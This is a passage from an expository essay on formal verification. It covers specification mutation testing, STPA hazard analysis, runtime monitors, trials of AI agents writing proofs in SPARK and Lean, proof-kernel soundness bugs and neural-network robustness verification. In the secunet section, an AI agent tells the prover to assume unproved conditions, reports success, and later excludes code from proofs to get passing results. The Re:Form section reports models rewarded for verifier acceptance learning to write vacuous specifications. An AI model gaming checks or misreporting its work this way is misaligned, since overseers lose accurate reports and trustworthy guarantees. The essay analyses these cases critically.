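Mutation testing automates the search for such gaps. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and reruns the verifier. If the changed program, called a mutant, still passes, the specification allows both versions. The toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues tried on IronFleet used the same idea.

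A surviving mutant does not always reveal a mistake in the specification. It may behave exactly like the original program, or the specification may deliberately allow the difference, as when it lets the programmer choose the sorting algorithm. To help distinguish these cases from mistakes, Ji and Xu's tool FAST, described in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, runs both the verifier and the project's ordinary tests on each mutant. If a mutant passes the verifier but fails a test, the specification omits a behaviour that someone wanted. If it passes both, a person usually has to examine it.

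Ji and Xu first tried FAST on the Diem Payment Network, a small program for digital payments, where it found 404 places to make a change. Sixteen mutants survived. Thirteen revealed gaps in the specification, which have since been repaired, and three were harmless. One of the 13 left out the step that adds 1 to an account's sequence number after each transaction. Without that step, an attacker could submit an old transaction again. As in IronFleet, the real program was correct, but the proof would not have caught such an error.

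Their other trial was on s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. It has 6,772 places to make a change, too many for FAST to try every combination, so FAST kept the mutants that came closest to passing and changed them further. After 72 hours it had 348 survivors. Ji and Xu examined 22 and judged that 21 revealed real gaps, but in choosing those 22 they had favoured mutants that failed a test, so this rate is weak evidence about the other 326.

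The method relies on the specification, the code and the tests having different gaps. Ji and Xu think separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program gives some reason to doubt that.

### Changing the specification instead

IronSpec makes the specification slightly stricter without changing the program. If the original proof still passes, the program does more than the unmodified specification required, and the developer has to decide whether the extra behaviour matters.

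IronSpec also includes two simpler techniques. An automatic check flags any specification that places no condition on part of the output or ignores part of the input. Developers can also write small proofs about particular values, such as a proof that the sorting specification rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. With the "ascending order" specification, this proof fails, and the verifier can prove that the specification accepts the output.

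Goldweber and colleagues applied these techniques to six publicly available verified systems and found ten specification bugs, all of which the developers confirmed. The automatic check gave the first hint of five bugs, the small proofs of three, and mutation of two. In an Amazon encryption library, the specifications of the main encryption and decryption functions were so weak that a function returning a single zero byte would have satisfied them.

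Three of the ten bugs were in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain agree even if some of them are malicious. The specification's environment assumption about what an attacker can do wrongly prevented the attacker from copying signatures out of certain messages. It also let the attacker forge signatures, which should be impossible. These errors hid each other. When the researchers corrected the restriction on copying, the proof of the whole system failed.

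Goldweber and colleagues count 13 false alarms among 61 surviving mutations. All 13 were among the 25 mutations from real systems, so the overall rate understates how common false alarms are there. The other 36 mutations came from small example programs, most with bugs planted on purpose. Eleven of the false alarms came from QBFT's description of the attacker, where a stricter version only makes the attacker weaker. A protocol that is safe against a strong attacker is also safe against a weaker one, so the proof still passes.

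### Proving that a specification is weak

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, replace the developer's judgement with a definition. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a second program that also passes verification, and an input for which the two programs give different results. To show that one is strong, it proves that any two outputs y₁ and y₂ allowed for the same input x must be equal:

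Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

Here Q is the postcondition. Anyone can recheck either kind of evidence with the verifier for Dafny, the programming language the tool works on.

One of the test programs calculates the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 would pass. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

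Silva and colleagues ran the tool on 3,910 small programs from two collections of benchmark problems. It settled 91.3 per cent of them automatically, and the researchers settled the rest by hand or with an AI agent, using the same checker. They found that 85 per cent of the specifications were weak. The share in real software may be very different, because one of the collections contains specifications that were meant to be weak.

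Some specifications that the collections labelled "strong" were weak. Where an AI system had produced the labels, 252 of the 359 "strong" specifications (70 per cent) were weak, counting only files that held one program. Where people had judged each specification, the figure was about 10 per cent, even though the programs were very short.

The tool can be wrong when it reports that a specification is weak only if Dafny or the checker is wrong, so it largely avoids the false alarms of ordinary mutation testing. But the weakness may be intended. The square-root specification allows any answer within its tolerance, and the level-crossing specification allows any delay up to 5 seconds, so both are weak by this definition. A strong specification can also be wrong. One allowed only a single answer for each input, but it was not the answer the task asked for.

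Mutation tools find program behaviour that the specification omits. They might have helped with Balancer, because a mutant that priced swaps differently could still have satisfied both properties Certora proved. They would probably not have helped with Hakuto-R, because the filter's design and code shared a false assumption.

### Writing models of existing code

Formal models can also reveal faults in programs that nobody has verified. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe a system of AI agents that does this in four steps:

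1. The agents read a program's code, documentation and bug reports. They write a model of it in TLA+, along with invariants.
2. They record events from real runs of the program and check that the model allows them. If it does not, they correct the model.
3. A model checker searches the model for a state that violates an invariant.
4. The agents try to make the real program go through the same sequence of events. They report a bug only if the program misbehaves.

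The fourth step is essential because 48.8 per cent of the violations that reached it came from mistakes in the model or the invariants, while 47.5 per cent were real bugs.

Cheng and colleagues report 249 bugs in 48 systems, 42 of them already known. They say none were false alarms, because the agents reproduced each bug in the real program. The developers' response is more independent evidence. They had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them and fixed 24 by the time of publication.

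One bug, present since 2021, was in a library for parallel programs that comes with GCC, a widely used compiler. In rare cases, when events happened in a particular order, a thread could wake up, fail to detect that work was waiting and go back to sleep, and the program would hang forever.

The model checker found 200 of the 249 bugs. The agents found the other 49 while reading and modelling the code, which supports the claim that writing a precise description exposes mistakes even without a proof.

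A wrong model does less harm when people use it to find faults than when they use it to certify a program, because certification could lead them to trust an unsafe program. When people are looking for faults, a wrong model may cause a false alarm, which the fourth step usually exposes, or hide a bug that would have gone unnoticed anyway. But if Specula finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that a program is correct, because Specula searches selected scenarios to a limited depth and checks the model against a limited number of real runs.

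Specula might also accept a mistake in the code as a rule, because about 87 per cent of the invariants were based at least partly on the program's own code and comments, and only 20 per cent on documentation or published literature. For example, a standard rule for databases like MongoDB is that a change counts as committed only once most of the servers have saved it to permanent storage. MongoDB can be set to relax this rule for speed, and Specula inferred a weaker rule from the history of the code. The weaker rule was right because the developers had relaxed the standard one deliberately. If they had done so by mistake, Specula might still have inferred the weaker rule.

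### Hazard analysis with STPA

Hazard analysis can find requirements missing from both the program and the specification, because it starts from the harm people want to avoid. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the ways each component can fail. Both methods concentrate on failures, so they can overlook accidents in which every component works as specified. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the older methods' assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

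Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. At the level crossing, the analysis would go like this:

1. List the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a collision between a train and a car. One hazard is a train on the crossing while the barrier is up, and another is a car trapped between lowered barriers.
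2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and with what information. The software controls the barrier motor, and the track sensor tells it when a train is coming.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too soon or too late.
4. Ask why each of these might happen, including because the controller has a wrong picture of the situation.

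The third and fourth steps might produce a table like this:

| Type of unsafe command | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | No "down" command as a train approaches | The sensor misses the train |
| Given when unsafe | "Up" while another train is near | The controller gets no signal from the second track |
| Given too late | "Down" 5 seconds after the signal from a train that arrives in 12 | The railway has introduced faster trains |
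| Ended too soon | The motor stops before the barrier is down | Ice has slowed the barrier |

Engineers can turn each row into a requirement, such as "never raise the barrier while any train is within 30 seconds of the crossing". STPA prompts them to ask whether a command could come too late, but they themselves still have to think of faster trains.

The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds every cause that other methods find, and more, but trials only partly support this. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart asked 21 students to use STPA, fault trees and FMEA on three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. The students produced more software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. They were beginners, and finding more requirements does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

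In a comparison on a car's collision avoidance system, STPA found more software errors but FMEA found more component failures, which contradicts the Primer. STPA did better on a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland, where it found all the hazard scenarios that earlier analyses had identified with several methods. Leveson's own group reported that an early version of STPA covered more than a high-quality fault tree for TCAS II.

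*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides about STPA, mentions a blind test by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies. EPRI used a reactor's coolant injection system to see which methods could identify an accident. Supporters of STPA say it was the only method that did. Because the test was blind, analysts could not work backwards from a known accident, but the test covered only one system.

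EPRI also concluded from its research that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital control systems, and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories later combined STPA with fault trees. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says only that STPA "can be more effective" for hazards with systemic causes.

Results also depend on the analysts. An earlier report from Sandia National Laboratories described the use of STPA until then as ad hoc and proposed a systematic procedure. Even a systematic procedure cannot show how many hazards remain, because nobody has a complete list to compare the results with.

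### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a program or device that checks a stated condition while a system runs and responds if the condition is false. It can check the assumptions a proof makes about the system's environment.

If the sensor at the level crossing is 400 metres down the track, the assumption that a train needs at least 30 seconds to arrive means that the train travels at no more than 48 km/h. A monitor can check this with a second detector 20 metres before the sensor. A train within the limit takes at least 1.5 seconds to travel between the two, while the train that arrives in 12 seconds takes only 0.6. When the monitor detects a train over the limit, it can send the "down" command at once instead of waiting up to 5 seconds for the main software. The barrier is then down after 10 seconds, 2 seconds before the 12-second train arrives.

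The monitor itself relies on the assumption that trains do not speed up after they pass the sensor. It also does not detect ice on the barrier unless someone adds a second check that times each descent. Monitors have the same gaps as the list of assumptions they are built from, because an engineer who never thought of the second controller would not write a monitor for it either.

A monitor also needs a safe response to what it detects. Ariane 5's inertial units correctly detected the overflow but shut themselves down. Hakuto-R's filter, also a kind of monitor, rejected a correct reading.

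Engineers can avoid listing every assumption by monitoring the requirement directly. At the crossing, a device could raise an alarm whenever a train is on the crossing and the barrier is not down, whatever the cause, but by then the train has arrived. A monitor that checks assumptions can act earlier, but only on assumptions someone has written down.

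## Trials of specifications and proofs written by AI

Klein and his colleagues spent about 20 person-years on just the proof of seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run tools and react to the results, can now produce some kinds of proof in hours. This could prevent failures, because most of the bugs researchers have found around verified systems were in code without proofs, and cost is one reason teams leave code unproved. But faster proofs don't correct a wrong specification, and if the same agent writes the specification, the program and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect all three.

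### Security software in Ada/SPARK

The largest trial described here comes from a German security company, secunet. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports how agents wrote encryption routines, secure network connections and a messaging client in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, and worked in a loop:

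1. The agent reads a published standard and writes tests and a specification.
2. It writes the program, along with the extra conditions that the proof tool needs.
3. It runs the tests and GNATprove, SPARK's proof tool.
4. For each condition that the tool can't prove, it works out whether the cause is a bug, a missing condition or a limit of the tool, and tries again.

Philipp chose the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. GNATprove proved all 49,280 verification conditions for about 78,000 lines of code. About a tenth of the conditions belong to a data structure that a person had written and specified.

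The proofs behind the total differ greatly in what they establish. For some parts, including the AES cipher and the hash functions, they show that the code computes the right result. For all the post-quantum schemes (designed to withstand quantum computers) and all the network protocols, they show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as an overflow or a read outside an array.

Philipp estimates that the agents cut the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate rests on one comparison, and he calls it illustrative. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar implementation of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on keys. With the agent, it took about six hours of supervision, a factor of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20. The proofs for both versions covered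 only run-time errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much time agents save on proofs that results are correct.

Two faults survived the proofs. One was in FrodoKEM, which has several parameter sets for different levels of security. The agent's encoding routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest set but too few for the larger ones, so only the tests for the larger sets exposed the fault. The proofs missed it because the specification was missing. Nobody had stated formally what the encoder should produce, and packing too few bits need not cause a run-time error. Philipp describes the fault, less accurately, as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

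The other fault was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides compute their encryption keys from a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening exchange, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session number. The standard requires

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

where ‖ joins the values end to end. The agent's program computed

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

Every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, also succeeded because that stage depends only on H. The first encrypted message then failed because the two sides had different keys. Testing the agent's program against itself would not have revealed the swap, since both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error. A proof of correct results might not have revealed it either, because an agent that misreads the standard can put the same mistake in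 the specification.

In an early version of another scheme, the agent failed to prove some conditions, told the proof tool to assume them, and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. Later, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places instead. He couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. The libcrux developers' build settings had a similar effect without any AI, but an agent that keeps trying for a passing result has more chances to find such a shortcut.

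### A proved compression library

Ten agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof tool. One of its main theorems states that for any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

A library that "compressed" data by copying it unchanged would satisfy this theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover files from other sources, such as an attacker. It is only part of the specification, because other proofs in lean-zip deal with the compression format itself.

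The test that drew attention to lean-zip used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation and handed the code to a Claude agent. The agent wasn't told that the code had proofs, in case it gave up early. Over about 19 hours it ran the program 105.8 million times and found two faults:

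- The part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, trusted the size written in a file's header. A tiny file that claimed to hold an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the size first.
- A function in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs in order to run, could reserve far too little memory when asked for an extremely large block. The program could then write past the end of the block. This affected every version of Lean up to that time, and a repair was pending when the post came out.

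Neither fault was in the verified code. Proofs that take little effort to write could remove faults like the archive one, because the agents could specify the archive reader and prove it correct too. The runtime is in the trusted base, so more proofs about lean-zip would not make it correct.

The absence of memory faults in lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it appears from the headline figure. Lean prevents many memory errors by design, and the unverified archive reader had none either. The theorem rules out wrong output, which this sort of fuzzing is worse at finding than crashes.

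### How well models write specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can turn a description in ordinary language into a correct specification, using 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each problem, an agent had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The researchers extended Verus to run these conditions on actual inputs and outputs, then checked whether each specification accepted and rejected the ones it should.

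Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions. The hacks supplied invalid inputs and wrong answers that real programmers had produced. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every test, and problems had more than 200 tests on average.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with a simple task, which is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list and return −1 if it isn't there. The last column describes what each error would mean for a proof:

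| Error | In the example | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Rejects lists with repeated numbers | The proof says nothing about those lists |
| Precondition too loose | Accepts unsorted lists | A correct program may fail |
| Postcondition too strict | Doesn't allow −1 | A correct program fails |
| Postcondition too loose | Accepts any position of the number, not only the first | A wrong program can pass |

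The errors in the middle two rows waste time, but they are likely to be noticed because the proof fails. Errors in the other two rows can leave an incorrect program with a valid proof.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 per cent. Three open models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Many of the open models' failures were specifications that didn't compile, which can't mislead anyone. GPT-5.3-Codex's failures are more worrying, because nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted all the valid inputs and correct answers in the tests but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong answer. It would have scored 76.6 per cent if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct answers.

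Writing a program was often easier for GPT-5.3-Codex than specifying it. The researchers looked at 187 problems where each input had only one right answer and the model had written a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python.

The contest problems are short, and their statements are unusually precise because contestants would complain about any ambiguity. A description of a railway or an infusion pump is longer and less precise. Even for the contest problems, some of the specifications that passed may be wrong, because a finite set of tests can miss errors.

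### Rewarding a model for passing the verifier

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) tried to train small models to write better specifications in Dafny. They gave the models finished programs and rewarded them for adding specifications that the verifier accepted.

The models learned to write specifications that were easy to prove. Some contained conditions such as "500 ≤ 5000", which are true of any program. In one case the program searched a grid for a princess, marked with the letter p. The reference specification required the returned position to contain a p. The trained model's version required only that the coordinates be within range or −1, so a program that always returned the top left corner would have passed.

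Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. If P is a precondition and Q a postcondition, the new specification has to satisfy two conditions, which Dafny can check:

P_ref ⇒ P_new

P_ref ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_ref)

The first means that the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The second means that, for those inputs, it promises at least as much about the result. The figures for the largest model, on 512 programs that it hadn't seen in training, were:

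| Reward | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's acceptance only | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Strength as well | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The verifier accepted fewer specifications from the model trained with the better reward, but more of them were useful. A team that compared the models only by verifier acceptance would have chosen the worse one.

The repair needs a reference specification, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references without a person checking each one. Some of them may be weak too, so the last column may overstate both models' performance. The method also works from the finished program, so it can turn a bug into a requirement. Yan and colleagues tried the trained model on six patterns of buggy code. In three cases it wrote the intended condition and Dafny rejected the program, which is encouraging, though six examples are very few.

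### What "verified" covers when models do the checking

Contest problems and small Dafny programs are very different from everyday software, where a change has to fit into a large existing program. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same reports in several ways.

When the agent worked without a specification, 85.0 per cent of its 500 repairs passed the projects' hidden tests. Models then searched for inputs on which each passing repair behaved differently from the developers' own. Only 58.2 per cent of the 500 passed both the tests and this search. Ma and colleagues describe the drop of 26.8 percentage points as a share of the repairs that had passed the tests, but the correct share is nearly a third. Some of the differences in behaviour may be harmless, because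 a bug report can leave room for more than one sensible repair.

When the agent wrote its own specification and proved a repair against it, the results hardly changed, ranging from 83.8 to 85.6 per cent depending on the proof tool. When the researchers supplied a specification, the average rose to 95.1 per cent. Part of the gain came from the specification showing which functions to change. When the researchers told the agent only where to make the repair, the result was 88.2 per cent, so the rest of the specification added about seven percentage points.

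The agents that wrote the supplied specifications could see the correct repair, which developers normally can't. In a separate test, the model had only the bug report and the project. On average across three proof tools, 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit. The usual failure was leaving part of the required behaviour unspecified, which happened in 42.5 per cent of cases. For example, a specification might describe one function correctly but omit another that the repair also had to change.

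Other models carried out that audit, and they also checked the 500 supplied specifications. A "verified" repair in this benchmark therefore depends on several links, and only one of them is a proof:

| Link | How Ma and colleagues checked it |
|---|---|
| From the bug report to the specification | Models looked for counterexamples, with the project's tests as a guide |
| From the specification to a program in the proof tool's language | Formal proof |
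| From that program to the actual Python repair | Models compared them; tests on at least 100,000 generated inputs |
| Assumptions about functions that the repair calls but doesn't change | Generated tests, and models looking for counterexamples |

The weakest link in the guarantee depends on the proof tool. Nagini verifies Python, so the researchers can test the verified program directly, but they needed 264 assumptions about other functions. With Lean they needed only three, but an agent had to translate the Lean program back into Python for testing, and they call this translation the weakest link.

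Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the models' verdicts are evidence, not proof. They write that there were too many cases to check them all by hand and that the ones they inspected were correct, but they don't say how many they inspected.

When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications it had written, it approved 49 of the 191 that were wrong, or 26 per cent. The auditors in SWE-Proof had a better chance of finding errors because they could run the proof tool and worked in panels. But if three auditors each missed a quarter of the bad specifications independently, a majority vote would still miss about one in six. Auditors built on the same model probably miss many of the same errors, which would make the vote even less useful.

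### The proof tool as a target

Even with a good specification, a proof gives no assurance if the tool that checks it accepts false proofs. This matters more when nobody reads the proofs, and AI-written proofs can be enormous. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has 13 million lines.

On 25 July 2026 a researcher published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that the halving-and-tripling program described earlier always reaches 1. The conjecture is still open, and the proof exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the flaw made it possible to prove any false statement, including 0 = 1.

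Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, and users rely on this list to spot proofs that rest on unproved assumptions. For the false proof, the list was empty. Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, also accepted the proof. Exploiting the flaw required code written for the purpose, so an honest author would be very unlikely to trigger it. The danger comes from proofs that other people or AI systems supply.

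A developer identified the flaw on 28 July. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, submitted a fix the same day, and a test version of Lean included it on 29 July. The flaw had been in every version up to 4.31.0, and as of 2 August no stable release included the fix. Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for critical software to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel. De Moura expects more such cases and commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

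*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, reported a different fault, in one of Lean's text functions. The function has a logical definition, which proofs use, and a compiled version, which the computer runs. The two gave different results for one extreme kind of input. A proof that used both could therefore reach a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, and this allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem.

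This fault was outside the kernel. A proof can use the compiled version only if it assumes that the compiler is right, and that assumption appears in the list of axioms, so anyone who read the list would have had a warning. Trail of Bits found the fault, which affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers corrected the most urgent part, a memory error, within about three hours and the rest within five days.

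### Which remedies fit which faults

Trail of Bits recommends more independent kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past several programs. This works against a mistake that only one programmer made. It failed in July, when Nanoda accepted the same false proof. Brossard doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that both checkers went wrong at the same difficult point, as some programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Separate checkers still take little effort compared with the proofs themselves, and running two is safer than running only Lean's own. But agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their faults were independent.

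A smaller kernel gives its developers fewer places to make a mistake. The July flaw was in the code that handles a complicated kind of data definition, so a kernel that didn't support such definitions could not have had it. Leaving them out would be less convenient, because Lean would have to translate them into simpler definitions before passing them to the kernel. The translation could also go wrong, but the kernel would still check the result.

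Neither remedy would have caught the FrodoKEM encoder error, the swapped SSH fields or the crash in lean-zip's archive reader, because nothing was wrong with the proof tool in those cases. For code that agents write in good faith, missing or weak specifications have so far been a far more common problem than kernel faults. A kernel flaw matters most when someone has a reason to cheat, or when an agent is rewarded for an accepted proof, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

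People can review specifications, and in Philipp's project a person noticed that the agent had assumed what it should have proved. But faster proofs don't reduce the time people need for this review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team spends 240 hours on a proof and 40 on checking the specification. If an agent cuts the proof to 12 hours, checking the specification rises from 14 to 77 per cent of the work, and a manager who wants to save more time will try to shorten that step next. Tools such as IronSpec and DafnyCert can direct reviewers to weak spots, and running a specification on examples, as Agarwal and colleagues do, lets people judge concrete cases instead of formulas.

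It also helps if the specification doesn't come from the agent that writes the program. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish specifications that proof tools can read, alongside the usual text. Many experts could then check one document, although any mistake they missed would reach every program based on it. He also suggests having independent agents write programs and tests from the same standard, so that if one agent misreads it, the results disagree. That would probably have exposed the swapped SSH fields, unless the agents used the same model and it misread the standard in the same way each time. For software that doesn't follow a published standard, such as the controller of a particular level crossing, someone still has to write the specification and check it against the crossing itself.

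## Neural networks and self-driving cars: what has been proved and what has failed on the road

The agents in those trials wrote ordinary programs, which people can read and specify piece by piece, but nobody writes the rules inside a neural network. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network is a fixed formula, so a proof tool can analyse it, but people still have to decide what the formula should do.

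Self-driving cars use neural networks to recognise what their cameras and other sensors pick up. Researchers have proved properties of individual networks, but as far as the public record shows, nobody had formally verified the whole self-driving system in any of the road cases below.

### Local robustness

Most proofs about networks concern local robustness. Interest in it grew out of adversarial inputs, which Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, describe as pairs of inputs that look the same to people but get very different results from the network. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if every input within a distance ε of x₀ receives the same label:

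if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then label(x) = label(x₀)

In a colour photograph, each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. With ε = 2/255, each value may rise or fall by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even a 32 × 32 image has 3,072 such values, which gives about 10²¹⁴⁷ permitted images, so testing them all is impossible.

Local robustness doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that labels every image "lorry" is robust everywhere. The permitted changes can also be very small compared with what happens on a road. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of problems about a moving camera, giving as examples a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

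### Carrying bounds through the layers

The simplest way to prove robustness is to work out the range of values each part of the network can take, layer by layer. Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The label is "pedestrian" if y is above 0. If x₀ = 2 and ε = 1, then x lies between 1 and 3, and the tool reasons as follows:

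1. h₁ lies between 1 and 3.
2. h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. y is therefore at least 1 − 2 = −1 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

Because −1 is below 0, the tool can't prove that the label stays the same. But y = x − (x − 1) = 1 for every x in the range, so the network is robust. The bound of −1 comes from using x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 3 in the second, although both neurons receive the same x. The range for y is 4 wide, twice the width of the range for x. If each further layer doubled the width, the range after 20 layers would be about a million times as wide as the range for x.

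Checking each quarter of the input range separately proves the property. For x between 1 and 1.5, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at least 0.5. The other three quarters give the same bound. This works well for a network with a few inputs, but cutting the range of each of 3,072 inputs into four would produce 4³⁰⁷² pieces.

The leading tools carry formulas through the layers instead of plain ranges. If a tool records that h₁ = x and h₂ = x − 1, it can subtract one from the other and get exactly 1. Neurons that are positive for some permitted inputs and zero for others, such as max(0, x − 2) here, are harder to handle. The tool can bound such a neuron's output between straight lines, which again loses some precision, or it can treat the two cases separately, which could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations for 300 such neurons.

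### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that their program, Reluplex, could often avoid most of those combinations. It first solves the linear part of the problem and then repairs, one at a time, the neurons whose values break the ReLU rule. It splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

Researchers tested neural network verification on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft from the family intended to succeed TCAS II. The networks were meant to replace a very large table of advisories. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses among five advisories. One property requires that the network not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some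 never finished.

Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools resolved all 186 queries about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Even a network with all ten properties might not keep aircraft apart, because that also depends on how both aircraft move after the advisory. Some tools, including CORA, can analyse how a network and the vehicle it controls behave together over a limited period.

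The competition also shows how far the tools have come on larger networks. Parameters are the weights and similar numbers that training sets.

| Network's task | Parameters | Questions answered by the best tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 | All 36 disproved |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 proved, 33 disproved |
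| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | All proved |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers made them shallow and narrow because such networks are hard to verify.

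The traffic-sign result matters most for driving. The largest of the three traffic-sign networks recognised over 96 per cent of German signs correctly, yet no tool proved any of the three robust for any image tested. The test used only three images per network, so it doesn't show that robust sign readers are impossible.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One network in the competition, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, labels 57.19 per cent of them correctly. For 35.49 per cent, a tool could prove that the label stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to 8 steps in 255. With a limit of 2 steps, a network of the same design labelled 83.54 per cent correctly, and the proof succeeded for 66.04 per cent. Neither network would be accurate enough to drive a car by itself.

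### Wrong answers from verification tools

A robustness proof normally treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding another 1 still changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which differs between processors and libraries.

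Jia and Rinard used such differences to defeat MIPVerify, a tool that is meant either to prove robustness or to find a counterexample:

1. They took an image for which MIPVerify reported the network robust and darkened it until the tool only just gave that answer.
2. They used the tool to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different label.
3. They added tiny random changes, still within the limit, until rounding errors tipped the actual network over to the other label.

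The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 tests, which paired each of 64 images with five ways of running the network. When the network used a fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors, the attack succeeded on 32 of the 64 images. The attack needs specially prepared images, so it doesn't show that ordinary photographs often cause such errors, but robustness is supposed to cover deliberate attacks too.

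CROWN, a less precise tool, couldn't prove robustness for any of the darkened images, so it gave no false proofs for them. Its loose bounds happened to leave a margin larger than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically to defeat CROWN as well. They therefore warn against claiming a slightly smaller ε than the tool has proved. A sound tool has to account for the rounding errors of the program that will run the network, and its proof may no longer apply if the network moves to faster hardware.

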